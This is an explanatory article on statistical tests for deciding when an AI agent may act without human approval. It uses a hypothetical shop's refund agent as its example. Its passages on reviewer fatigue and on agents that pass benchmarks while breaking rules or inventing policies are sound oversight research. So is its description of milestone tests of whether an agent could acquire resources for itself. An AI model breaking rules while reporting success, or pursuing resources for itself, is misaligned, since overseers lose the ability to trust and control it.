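# Statistical rules for granting an automated system wider permissions

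## What a promotion decision is and what a clean record can show

Promotion is the decision to let an automated system take a kind of action with less human review than before. Organisations face this decision when they use AI agents, which are programs built on language models that use software tools to do things like send messages, change database entries or move money. At first, a person usually approves each of a new agent's actions before it takes effect. If the agent's record stays good, the organisation may let it act alone. The statistical question is how good and how long the record has to be. Factory inspectors and doctors worked on the same question long before AI agents existed, when they decided whether to accept a shipment of parts or how far to trust an operation that had so far gone well.

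*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) formally defines an agent's permissions as an "envelope", the set of requests the agent may carry out. Under its definition, a change must meet the organisation's conditions for promotion if it allows even one consequential request that the old envelope excluded. Removing an approval step or raising a spending limit would both count. This broad definition is useful because changing a number in a settings file can widen an agent's permissions as much as a formal sign-off can, and is easier to overlook.

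### The refund agent

A hypothetical online shop has a customer-service agent that proposes three kinds of action: refunds of up to $50, refunds of up to $1,000, and permanent account deletions. A member of staff reads each proposal and approves or rejects it. On a typical day the agent proposes 200 small refunds, ten large ones and one deletion. After a month, the staff have approved several thousand small refunds without finding one that was wrong. The shop now has to decide whether to keep requiring staff approval.

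OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* advises companies to have humans oversee sensitive, irreversible or high-stakes actions, such as large refunds, "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". It doesn't specify how much confidence is enough or how to measure it.

A trial is one recorded occasion on which the agent acted, or proposed to act, and someone judged the outcome. A failure is a trial with an unacceptable outcome, such as a refund that the shop's policy does not allow. The shop defines "unacceptable" in writing before it starts counting. A clean trial is one in which nobody found a failure. Because reviewers miss some failures, a clean trial can still be a failure.

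Each trial belongs to an action class, a set of actions similar enough in risk and difficulty to share one record and one permission. The shop has three such classes. A record in one class does not by itself carry over to another. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), hundreds of clean restarts of a service establish nothing about whether the same system can safely replace passwords and keys. Likewise, several thousand good small refunds give the shop very little evidence about whether the agent deletes the right accounts.

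### Why review cannot simply continue

Keeping a human reviewer permanently would be the cautious course, but reviewing takes time and is tiring. If each review takes two minutes, the small refunds alone require 400 minutes of work a day, or nearly seven hours. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents, and 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

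Tired reviewers often approve actions without reading them. In the same survey, 64% of developers said that they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Those who read the agent's code carefully were nearly as likely to say this as the others (61% against 67%). These are volunteers' accounts of their own habits, but an experiment gave results consistent with them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has traditionally asked its user for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. In the experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions in which one ordinary prompt was replaced by a request to run a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5%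 after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published the figures to support replacing the prompts with an automatic check, and testers in a practice environment had less to lose than people working on their own projects. The true rate of catching dangerous commands may well be higher. The decline over the session is harder to explain by low stakes, because the stakes were as low at the start as at the end.

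Some users turn off review themselves. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents and file systems, traces 105 of 290 reports partly to user review. Automatic approval figured in 80 of them, and some users turn it on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, argue that operators tend to switch off any control that interrupts them at every consequential action. A long string of approvals doesn't prove trust either, since it may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions.

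All of this evidence comes from programming, where prompts interrupt a person who is trying to do something else. A refund clerk whose whole job is to review may stay attentive for longer, but the shop should not count on that when the clerk reviews 200 near-identical proposals a day. If the clerk stops reading them, the agent has in effect gained its promotion without anyone deciding on it.

### Two ways to be wrong

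An agent's failure rate is the unknown probability that it fails on one trial. The tolerated failure rate is the highest failure rate at which the wider permission would still be acceptable. The shop can promote an agent whose failure rate is above the tolerated rate, which is a false promotion, or hold back an agent whose failure rate is at or below it, which is a false refusal.

Industrial quality control has a matching pair. In acceptance sampling, an inspector examines some items from a lot and accepts or rejects the whole lot according to the number of defects. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, a page of the US standards agency's handbook, names each risk after the party that suffers. The chance of rejecting a good lot is the producer's risk, and the chance of accepting a bad one is the consumer's risk. Typical values for either run from 0.2 down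 to 0.01. False refusal corresponds to the producer's risk and false promotion to the consumer's. (The textbook labels can confuse. NIST gives the name "Type I error" to the rejection of a good lot, whereas a test that starts from the assumption that the agent is not good enough has false promotion as its Type I error.)

The shop is a less clear-cut case, because either kind of error can hurt both the shop and its customers. When the agent pays out small refunds wrongly, the shop loses the money. When it deletes the wrong account, the loss falls on a customer who had no say in the promotion. The shop bears most of the burden of a false refusal because it has to keep paying reviewers, but customers also have to wait. A false refusal can also do harm elsewhere, because reviewers give harmless $50 refunds the attention that the day's one deletion needs.

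### What ten clean trials leave open

Suppose the agent's first ten small refunds are all clean. The usual estimate of a failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of trials, which here is zero. That is almost certainly too low, because it is correct only if the agent cannot fail, which is implausible for a system that interprets customers' complaints.

Doctors know the problem well. Some surgeons were claiming series of operations without a death or even a complication. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them that a complication missing from a series can still happen. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) say in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that a record with no occurrences indicates that the probability is low but does not imply that it is zero.

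We need a model to say how low. The simplest assumes that each trial fails with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, so the probability that *n* trials are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to ten trials and shows what each failure rate would mean for the shop once the agent pays 200 refunds a day on its own.

| True failure rate | Chance of ten clean trials | Wrong refunds per day, on average |
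|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.4% | 2 |
| 5% | 59.9% | 10 |
| 10% | 34.9% | 20 |
| 25.9% | 5.0% | 52 |
| 40% | 0.6% | 80 |

An agent that gets one refund in twenty wrong would still complete ten trials without an error about six times in ten. If the shop tolerates a failure rate of at most 1%, this agent is unacceptable, but a rule of promoting after ten clean trials would promote it more often than not.

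Ten clean trials can rule out high failure rates. An agent that fails 40% of the time, for example, hardly ever produces ten clean results. By convention, statisticians often exclude every failure rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest remaining rate is the upper bound at 95% confidence. For ten clean trials it is 25.9%, the solution of (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05. Taneja and Weber use this figure to argue against the common rule of "ten clean approvals", since a clean record that short is still compatible with a failure rate of about 25%. Solving the same equation for the number of trials gives the length of clean record needed for any tolerated failure rate.

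The coin model is a simplification because it assumes that failures are independent and that the failure rate is constant. A faulty batch of kettles may bring in forty complaints in one morning, and an agent that misreads the policy on kettles will get all forty wrong. The failure rate can also change when the supplier updates the model or when customers learn which wording gets them money. Taneja and Weber treat the number of trials calculated from the coin model as a minimum, because an agent's repeated actions on one resource resemble each other. Later steps in the decision relax both assumptions.

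### Why the upper bound is not a forecast

The 95% describes the method used to calculate the 25.9% bound. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* defines a 95% confidence interval as one produced by a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples, whatever that value is. If many shops tested many agents and each calculated its upper bound this way, the bound would fall below the agent's true failure rate in at most one case in twenty. Any single bound is either high enough or too low, so the 95% is not the chance that this agent's failure rate lies below 25.9%. Nor is 25.9% the chance that the eleventh refund goes wrong. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* lists the first of these misreadings among the common fallacies, and adds that even the 95% holds only if every assumption behind the calculation is correct. For the shop,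 this means that refunds must behave like flips of the bent coin.

A forecast for the eleventh refund requires a further ingredient, an opinion about the failure rate from before the trials. Statisticians call it a prior. Under the uniform prior, every failure rate between 0 and 100% is equally probable at the start. The ten clean trials then change the weights. Each failure rate keeps a share of its weight equal to the chance that it gave to ten clean trials, so that 1% keeps about nine tenths and 40% keeps almost nothing. The average failure rate under the new weights is the predicted chance that the next trial fails:

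∫ *p*(1 − *p*)¹⁰ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)¹⁰ d*p* = 1/132 ÷ 1/11 = 1/12, or about 8.3%

Both integrals run from 0 to 1, and for *n* clean trials the result is 1/(*n* + 2). The forecast is much lower than the upper bound because it averages over all the failure rates, and most of the weight is now on rates well below 25.9%.

The uniform prior also lets us state the probability that the failure rate is below a given bound, which people wrongly read into the confidence level. Winkler and colleagues calculate that after ten clean trials, the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below 23.8%. This is close to the confidence bound but means something different. The uniform prior is also less neutral than it sounds, because it implies a 50% chance, before the first trial, that the agent fails more than half the time. A team that knows anything about its agent would start from a different prior and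 get a different forecast.

Winkler and colleagues had a personal reason to care about the difference between an upper bound and a prediction. Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she was ill depended on the test's false-alarm rate, which had to be estimated because the test had not yet given any false alarms. With the predicted rate of 1 in 14,000, which drew on expert opinion about the test as well as its record, the chance of illness was about 5%. The 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate was meant to be cautious, but using it lowered the chance of illness to about 2%.

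The shop should compare the upper bound with the tolerated failure rate, because a short clean record may be luck. It should use the forecast to decide how much money to set aside for wrong refunds.

### What the shop has to choose

The decision requires five choices, which the shop should make before it looks at the record. The first is the action class, which determines, for example, whether a $40 refund and a $900 refund share a record. The second is the tolerated failure rate, which is a judgement about harm that data cannot supply. The third is the confidence level, which sets the risk of false promotion the shop will accept. The fourth is the test, which may be a single count after a fixed number of trials or a running score that staff can check every day. The fifth is the exposure, the number of actions the agent may take under the permission before the next decision. At a failure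 rate of 1%, an exposure of 200 small refunds means two wrong ones on average, and an exposure of 20,000 means two hundred. For some classes, no combination of these choices will lead to promotion. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that rare and serious failures may require more observations than a deployment can plausibly gather. At one account deletion a day, the shop needs ten days to collect ten trials.

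## Defining the action, the trial and the failure before counting

Two careful people can count the same month of refunds and get different failure rates because one treats a corrected refund as a success and the other as a failure. Such choices also matter in research on coding agents. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, asked whether code from agents stays unmodified for longer than code from people. They re-ran the designs of five published studies on one dataset, and in each case changing a single choice was enough to change the result.

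The shop writes its definitions down before counting because staff who settled them afterward could find a reason to leave out almost any embarrassing case. It can settle most of the definitions by asking what would have happened if nobody had reviewed a given proposal. Promotion removes the reviewer, so the record has to show how the agent works without the reviewer's help.

### Where an action class ends

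*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* explains why an agent's clean restarts of a service are no evidence that it can safely replace passwords and keys. A restart affects a running process, and a second restart can often undo the damage, so an agent can restart services perfectly for a year without facing the problems that come with replacing a key. Replacing a key changes settings in many places, cuts off programs that still use the old key, and may lock out the people who would have to repair the mistake.

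Reversibility is a good first criterion for classifying actions. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, sort agent actions into twelve classes, from reading data, through drafting and internal record-keeping, to moving funds and changing access permissions. But a $40 refund and a $900 refund both move funds, so the shop must also consider the amount. Sometimes the target matters most. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing in which agents may edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but must ask before writing anywhere else in the home directory. The action is the same, but a write outside the project could alter the agent's own permissions.

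If a class of actions is too wide, a low failure rate on common actions can mask a high one on rare actions. Suppose the agent gets 0.5% of small refunds and 10% of large ones wrong. With 200 small and ten large refunds a day, it averages one wrong refund of each kind daily. A shop that pooled them would count two failures in 210 trials, or 0.95%, and the agent would pass under a 1% limit. The shop would then let it issue refunds of up to $1,000 on its own, despite its 10% failure rate on large ones.

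Narrow classes avoid this but take longer to collect enough cases. The shop collects a thousand small refunds in five days. If it split them into twenty equal classes by type of complaint, each class would take 100 days to reach a thousand. Someone must also maintain the rules that assign proposals to classes. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the same tension in approval rules, where coarse categories block safe actions and very fine ones are a burden to maintain.

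A reasonable compromise is to split classes where the harm or the likely cause of failure differs, and to record finer details, such as the type of complaint, as labels. Staff can then look for subgroups with high failure rates without giving each subgroup its own permission. The shop also has to close loopholes at the boundaries between classes. For example, an agent that may refund up to $50 could pay a $90 claim in two halves, so the limit should apply to the total refunded on an order.

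### Approved, modified and correct

Once the class of action is fixed, the obvious measure is how often reviewers approve. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* separates this from three other measures. To compare them, suppose the agent proposes 200 small refunds in a day. On 30 of them it wrongly includes the delivery charge, which the shop's policy does not refund. The clerk removes the charge each time and approves the rest.

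| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Proposals approved ÷ proposals reviewed | 200/200 = 100% |
| Unmodified approval rate | Proposals approved without a human change ÷ proposals reviewed | 170/200 = 85% |
| Modification rate | Proposals changed by a human ÷ proposals reviewed | 30/200 = 15% |
| Outcome correctness | Outcomes that meet the written definition ÷ outcomes judged | 200/200 = 100% |

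Two of the four figures are perfect, yet without the clerk this agent would pay 30 wrong refunds a day. Even outcome correctness doesn't count these errors, because the clerk corrected the refunds before the shop paid them. To decide whether to promote the agent, the shop has to judge the outcome each of the agent's original proposals would have had. By that standard the agent was right 170 times out of 200.

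Corrections are common in practice. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, studied 567 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that developers had made with Claude Code. Maintainers merged (accepted) 83.8% of them, but only 54.9% of the merged ones needed no further changes, so about 46% of all the pull requests were merged unchanged. Some revisions fixed bugs and others tidied the style. Pull requests written by people needed revision nearly as often, so a revision alone doesn't show that an agent is bad.

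The shop therefore needs to record what the clerk changed. A threshold for unmodified approvals treats correcting a comma in the message to the customer the same as correcting the amount. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a practitioner's proposal to set this threshold at roughly 95%, and notes that no measurement supports the number. The approval screen also has to allow edits. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some tools let the user approve, edit or reject an action, but the most common products offer only yes or no, with an option to remember the answer. A clerk with only those two buttons might reject the wrong amount and type in the right one by hand, and the log would show the rejection but not the reason for it.

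Approval also depends on who is approving. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at agents' fixes for slow software. Projects that had previously merged at most 40% of agents' pull requests accepted 33% of the fixes, while projects that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. Some projects may give agents easier work, but among fixes by the agent Copilot that maintainers closed without comment, the accepted ones came from projects with higher past merge rates even though they were similar to the rejected ones in size and description.

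Each class of action needs its own definition of a correct outcome. A restart command can finish without an error message and still leave the service broken. Refunds are harder to classify because the agent can reach the right result in the wrong way. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) tested three models on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a retailer. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark had marked as successful contained a violation, such as a broken rule or an invented policy. GPT-5, one of the three models, also judged the runs, so the exact range is uncertain, but such violations do occur. The shop should count a skipped identity check as a failure even when the right person receives the right amount, because the next customer may be an impostor.

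### What counts as one trial

The unit of counting can be a single action, a whole task or a day. If the agent gets 1% of refunds wrong and the errors are independent, it will make at least one error on 87% of days with 200 refunds (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87). Either refunds or days can work as the unit, provided the shop states its tolerated failure rate in the same one.

Counting in small units makes the record look longer than it is. Rahman and colleagues had 854,139 lines of code, but these came from only 2,802 pull requests in 215 projects. They ran 22 analyses comparing code by the coding agent Devin with human code across projects. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of the analyses found that people modified Devin's code sooner. When they allowed for the similarity of lines within a project, only three did, no more than they would expect by chance. Similarly, if a customer complains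 about three items from one order and the agent reads the policy once, the shop should count one trial, because it has learned about only one decision. If someone clicks "always allow", the next hundred actions should not count as a hundred approved trials, since nobody judged them.

The shop must also decide which proposals to count in the denominator of its failure rate. Suppose that on another day there are 200 proposals. The clerk approves 188, all of them correct, and rejects six. The other six expire because nobody reviews them before closing time. If the shop counts only the refunds it paid, it finds no failures in 188 trials. But it paid only the refunds that the clerk approved, so this count leaves out the errors that promotion would let through.

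Counting every rejection as a failure would be wrong too. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, inspected 353 rejected pull requests and found clear failures by the agent in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% had causes in the project's workflow, such as duplicated work or inactivity, and the remaining 33.1% had no visible reason. The shop should check what would have happened if each rejected refund had been paid. A duplicate might be blameless in a software project, but a duplicate refund from an unsupervised agent would have paid the customer twice. Suppose five of the six rejected refunds were wrong and the clerk rejected the sixth by mistake. A colleague then reviews the six expired proposals and finds one more error. The failure rate is six in 200, or 3%, whereas counting failures only among paid refunds gave zero. Expired proposals are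 worth reviewing because clerks may put off the difficult ones.

Some occasions produce no proposal. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps every scheduled attempt in the denominator of its combined score and gives zero to those that end abnormally. This suits a measure of usefulness, but a promotion record for refunds mainly concerns wrong payments, so the shop can log abandoned conversations separately, as long as they still go to staff after promotion. It should do the same for requests that the agent declines. Otherwise an agent that does very little can look good. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, because some of them required leaving the booking unchanged.

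Finally, some events are not trials, such as a test message from a staff member. The US military appendix *System Failure Definition/Scoring Criteria* has a "No-test" category for such incidents. The shop should decide in advance which kinds of events count as no-tests and publish their number beside the record, so that failures are not classified as no-tests.

### Near misses and late harm

A near miss is an error that something stopped before it did harm. Whether it counts as a failure depends on what stopped it. *MIL-M-53078(ME)*, a US military specification for a mounting kit, requires 22 missions without a relevant failure, and doesn't count a malfunction as relevant if the operator can remedy it within two minutes. That is sensible for equipment that will always have an operator. The shop is deciding whether to remove its operator, the clerk, so it has to count every material error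 the clerk catches as a failure.

A software limit that stays in place after promotion is different. If the agent tries to pay $400 and the payment system blocks anything above $50, no money leaves the shop, with or without a clerk. The shop can record such attempts separately from failures, but it should not ignore them. Under the scheme of Hsu and colleagues, a failed safety requirement blocks the whole claim of reliability even when average performance is high. The shop could similarly delay promotion after any blocked attempt until someone has explained it.

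Other errors surface only after the refund has gone out. A stock count may show that the customer never returned the item, or the bank may report that it had already reversed the payment. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed merged pull requests from five coding agents for 30 days. In 22.9% of cases, a later fix touched at least one of the same files, but in only 4.5% did a fix repair the specific change the agent had made. Half of the fixes arrived within the first week.

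They also excluded pull requests that they could not observe for the full 30 days, which left 4,505 of 6,774. The shop needs the same rule. Recent trials will look better than they are if it counts a refund as clean on the day it is paid, and worse if it enters failures at once but holds clean trials back. The simplest solution is to enter each day's proposals together after 30 days, although about 6,000 refunds will then always be waiting. The shop should still act on a serious failure the day someone finds it, and it should correct the old entry if a failure appears after 30 days. Some errors will never be found, which will make the agent look more reliable than it is.

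### Which system the record describes

"The refund agent" is too vague a name for the thing on trial. Hsu and colleagues attach their evidence to a deployment, which they identify by at least:

- the model and its version
- the harness (the software that connects the model to its tools) and its policy settings
- the available tools
- the credentials and roles
- the operating environment
- the accountable owner
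- the time at which this configuration was in force

A model's name alone does not identify the system being tested. Zhang and colleagues combined four models with four harnesses and found that the ranking of the harnesses changed with the model and the task. Small changes to one product can also matter. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a decline in the product's quality in spring 2026 to three changes around the models: a lower default setting for how long they reasoned, a bug that discarded earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write more briefly. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from the instruction, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop for two models on one evaluation.

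An agent that keeps notes between conversations can change even without an update. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* lists changes to stored memory and learned skills among those that may make previously sound evidence inapplicable. How much of the record still counts after such a change is a separate decision.

The description should also include the reviewer because, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out, when one person reviews every proposal, the record measures that person and the agent together. Hsu and colleagues would examine how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals. If the log shows reflexive acceptance, they classify the deployment as already working without approval of each action, whatever its settings require.

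### A definition sheet for refunds of up to $50

The shop completes this sheet before the first trial. The version numbers are invented.

| Item | Definition |
|---|---|
| Action class | Refunds to the original payment method, up to a total of $50 per order. Vouchers and larger refunds are outside the class. |
| Trial | One order for which the agent proposes a refund, however many items it covers. |
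| What staff judge | The agent's original proposal, before any edit. |
| Failure | Wrong customer, order or amount; a refund that the policy excludes; a duplicate payment; a skipped identity check; a false statement to the customer about the policy. |
| Harmless edit | A change of wording that leaves the recipient, the amount and the meaning the same. |
| Rejected proposals | Stay in the count. A second clerk decides whether the refund would have been a failure. |
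| Expired proposals | Stay in the count. A clerk judges them on the next working day. |
| No-test events | Staff test messages, and proposals lost in a payment-system outage. The shop reports their number with the record. |
| Near misses | Attempts that the $50 payment limit blocks. Staff log them separately, and each one delays promotion until someone has explained it. |
| Declined or abandoned requests | Separate log. Staff handle these requests before and after promotion. |
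| Late harm | Each day's trials enter the record together after 30 days. Failures found later correct the original entry. |
| Measures reported | Failures ÷ trials, with the approval, unmodified approval and modification rates beside it. |
| System | Model version 3.2 with automatic updates off; harness 2.0; prompt file 14; tools for order lookup, refunds and messages; a refund credential limited to $50 per order; live shop environment; no memory between conversations. |
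| Reviewers | Three named clerks in rotation. The log records who decided, how long it took and what they changed. |
| Changes that close this record | Any change to the system described above. The shop opens a new record and decides separately what to carry over. |
| Owner and date | Head of customer service, 1 March. Counting starts on 2 March. |

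## How many clean trials a fixed-size test requires

Once the shop has written down its definitions, it can calculate how many trials it needs before it lets the agent pay small refunds alone. The simplest method is a fixed-size test, in which the shop chooses the number of trials in advance, collects them all and checks the result once. Suppose the shop tolerates a 1% failure rate (chosen in a later step), accepts a 5% risk of false promotion, and will promote the agent only if every trial is clean.

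### The formula for a clean record

The chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, as before, so the test has to be long enough that an agent at the 1% limit would pass at most 5% of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking natural logarithms brings *n* down from the exponent, which gives *n* × ln 0.99 ≤ ln 0.05. Since ln 0.99 is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.07

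The shop therefore needs 299 clean trials. An agent with a failure rate above 1% is even less likely to pass, so no unacceptable agent has more than a 5% chance of passing. For any tolerated failure rate *p* and permitted error *δ*, the required number of clean trials is ln *δ* ÷ ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

| Tolerated failure rate | Clean trials at 95% confidence | Clean trials at 99% confidence |
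|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

At 200 proposals a day, the agent produces 299 small refunds in a day and a half. The same number of large refunds takes a month, and 299 account deletions take about ten months. If the shop tolerated only one wrong deletion in a thousand, it would have to watch 2,995 deletions, which would take more than eight years.

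Taneja and Weber use this formula to propose thresholds for coding agents. They would require 29 clean runs for documentation edits (10% tolerated failure rate), 59 for ordinary shell commands (5%) and 149 for changes to business logic (2%). They set the tolerated rate at zero for actions such as deleting a code repository. No number of clean runs is then enough, because the formula divides by ln(1 − 0), which is zero.

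### The rule of three

Two approximations make the formula easy to solve mentally. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, or nearly −3, and for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. The equation *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 then becomes *np* = 3, so after *n* clean trials the upper bound on *p* at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" in 1983, in a medical article called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/*n*.

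Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb. The upper bound on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the number of operations in the series.

Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) explain the rule as meaning that if an event did not occur among *n* patients, it is still quite possible to see three events among another *n*. So after 299 clean refunds, the shop could quite possibly find three wrong ones among the next 299.

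The approximation is very accurate for planning a test. Dividing 3 by the tolerated rate gives 30, 60, 300 and 3,000 trials for the four rows of the table, which is one to five more than needed. It is poor for calculating a bound from a short record. After ten clean trials it gives 30%, while the exact figure is 25.9%. In one of two letters published as Browne and Eddings (2002), *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, Browne reports that 3/*n* is too high by at least 20% for fewer than nine trials, by 7.8% at 20 and by just over 2% at 80. These errors are on the cautious side. Browne recommends 3/(*n* + 1.7), which stays within about 1% of the exact bound for more than three trials but is sometimes slightly too low.

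The exact formula is easy to get wrong, and Browne's letter says few people outside statistics know it. The letter gives the bound as 1 − 0.95^(1/*n*), which Winkler and colleagues corrected to 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) in their reply. The mistake was to use the confidence level in place of the permitted error. After ten clean trials, the incorrect formula would give the shop an upper bound of 0.5%, about a fiftieth of the correct one. Winkler and colleagues also question the need for shortcuts now that everyone has a computer, but the shop can still use 3/*n* to check its spreadsheet's result.

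### What a stricter test costs

Lowering the tolerated failure rate tenfold requires about ten times as many trials. Raising the confidence level adds far fewer, because the number of trials is proportional to the logarithm of the permitted error. At a 1% tolerated failure rate, cutting the risk of false promotion from 5% to 1% raises the requirement by about half, from 299 trials to 459. Cutting the risk to 0.1% raises it to 688.

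Taneja and Weber warn that an operator who tests 100 separate permissions at 95% confidence should expect to grant about five of them wrongly. That is the worst case, in which the agent's failure rate is at the tolerated limit for all 100. The operator can guard against it by dividing the 5% among the tests, so that each has at most a 0.05% chance of wrongly granting a permission. At a tolerated failure rate of 1%, each test then needs 757 clean trials, about two and a half times as many as a test with a 5% chance of error. The shop, with three action classes, would need 408 for each class.

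When a single failure does the harm, a tenfold stricter failure rate requires ten times as many clean trials. The number grows more slowly when the harm takes several steps in succession. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, 2026) analyse tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, such as acquiring resources for itself. Evaluators split the task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared position before each one. A result is clean if the agent does not reach the milestone. If the agent must pass four milestones in one unbroken run, the number of clean results needed grows roughly with the fourth root of one over the tolerated risk, so a tenfold stricter limit requires only about 1.8 times as many. The number still depends on the logarithm of the permitted error.

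The number of attempts a test record can support depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. With ten clean results at each of the four milestones and 97.5% confidence, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues can hold the risk of completion to 1% over 169 attempts if each failure sends the agent back to the start, but over only ten if the agent keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in real use than it was in the test, which the test cannot establish. The shop cannot benefit from multiple milestones in this way, since one wrong refund is already a failure.

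### Good agents that do not pass

The calculation so far has controlled only the risk of false promotion, but the same formula also gives the risk of false refusal. If the agent's true failure rate is 0.1%, a tenth of the rate the shop allows, its chance of 299 clean trials is 0.999²⁹⁹, or about 74%, so the test wrongly refuses it about one time in four. An agent that fails 0.5% of the time, half the allowed rate, passes only 22% of the time.

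A test's power is the chance that an acceptable agent passes it. For a power of 90%, the agent's failure rate *q* must satisfy (1 − *q*)²⁹⁹ = 0.9, which gives *q* = 0.035%. The agent therefore needs a failure rate about 28 times lower than the tolerated rate to be reasonably sure of promotion. This ratio is close to ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9, or 28.4, whatever the tolerated rate. Raising the confidence to 99% takes only 160 more trials, but the shop then refuses more good agents. The failure rate has to be about 44 times lower than the tolerated rate, and the agent with the 0.1% failure rate passes the 459-trial test only 63% of the time.

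### Tests that allow failures

The remedy is a longer test with room for a failure or two. If the shop allows one failure, an agent can pass in two ways: with no failures, or with exactly one, which can fall on any of the *n* trials. The chance of passing is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

An agent with a failure rate at the 1% limit has a 0.86% chance of no failures in 473 trials and a 4.12% chance of exactly one, so its chance of passing a test that allows one failure is 4.98%. With 472 trials that chance is just over 5%, so 473 is the smallest number of trials that keeps it below 5%. A test that allows two failures must also include the chance of exactly two, and it needs 628 trials.

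These numbers come from the Clopper-Pearson bound. Given *k* failures in *n* trials, the bound is the failure rate at which *k* or fewer failures would occur exactly 5% of the time. With no failures, it reduces to the formula for a clean record. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses the bound to decide whether to accept control software from outside vendors, and computes it as a quantile of the beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k*. In a spreadsheet this is BETA.INV(0.95, *k*+1, *n*−*k*). One failure in 299 trials gives a bound of 1.58%, so the agent does not meet the 1% limit even though it failed in only 0.33% of its trials.

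Many textbooks teach a simpler interval based on the normal curve, but it is unsafe here because its width shrinks to zero when no failures are recorded, as if the agent could never fail. GS and colleagues reject such intervals because they cover the true value much too rarely when failure rates are close to zero. The Clopper-Pearson bound is conservative. Because failures come in whole numbers, its true confidence is at least 95% and usually somewhat higher.

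Each test in the table below has just under a 5% chance of promoting an agent at the 1% limit. The tests differ in how often they promote better agents.

| Failures allowed | Trials | Passes if true rate is 0.5% | Passes if true rate is 0.2% | Passes if true rate is 0.1% | True rate that passes 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 55% | 74% | 0.035% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 76% | 92% | 0.11% |
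| 2 | 628 | 39% | 87% | 97% | 0.18% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 93% | 99% | 0.23% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% | 98% | over 99% | 0.30% |

Allowing one failure brings the largest improvement. An agent then needs a failure rate about one-ninth of the tolerated rate to have a 90% chance of passing, compared with 1/28 under the clean-record test. Each further allowed failure helps less but also adds fewer trials. The first adds 174 trials, the second 155 and the third 145. The increase falls towards 100, the average number of trials an agent at the 1% limit takes to fail once.

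For a 5% tolerated rate and 90% confidence, GS and colleagues calculate that an agent must complete 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two or 2,275 with a hundred. An agent can therefore pass the largest of these tests with an observed failure rate of 4.4%, close to the limit. Their experiments with simulated robots used 10,000 runs for each setting. One controller failed in 2.87% of its runs and still passed against the 5% limit, because its upper bound was 3.28% even after a correction for testing nine settings at once. A record with 287 failures can thus be stronger evidence of meeting a 5% limit than a clean record of 30 trials, which cannot rule out failure rates up to 9.5%.

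### When to allow a failure

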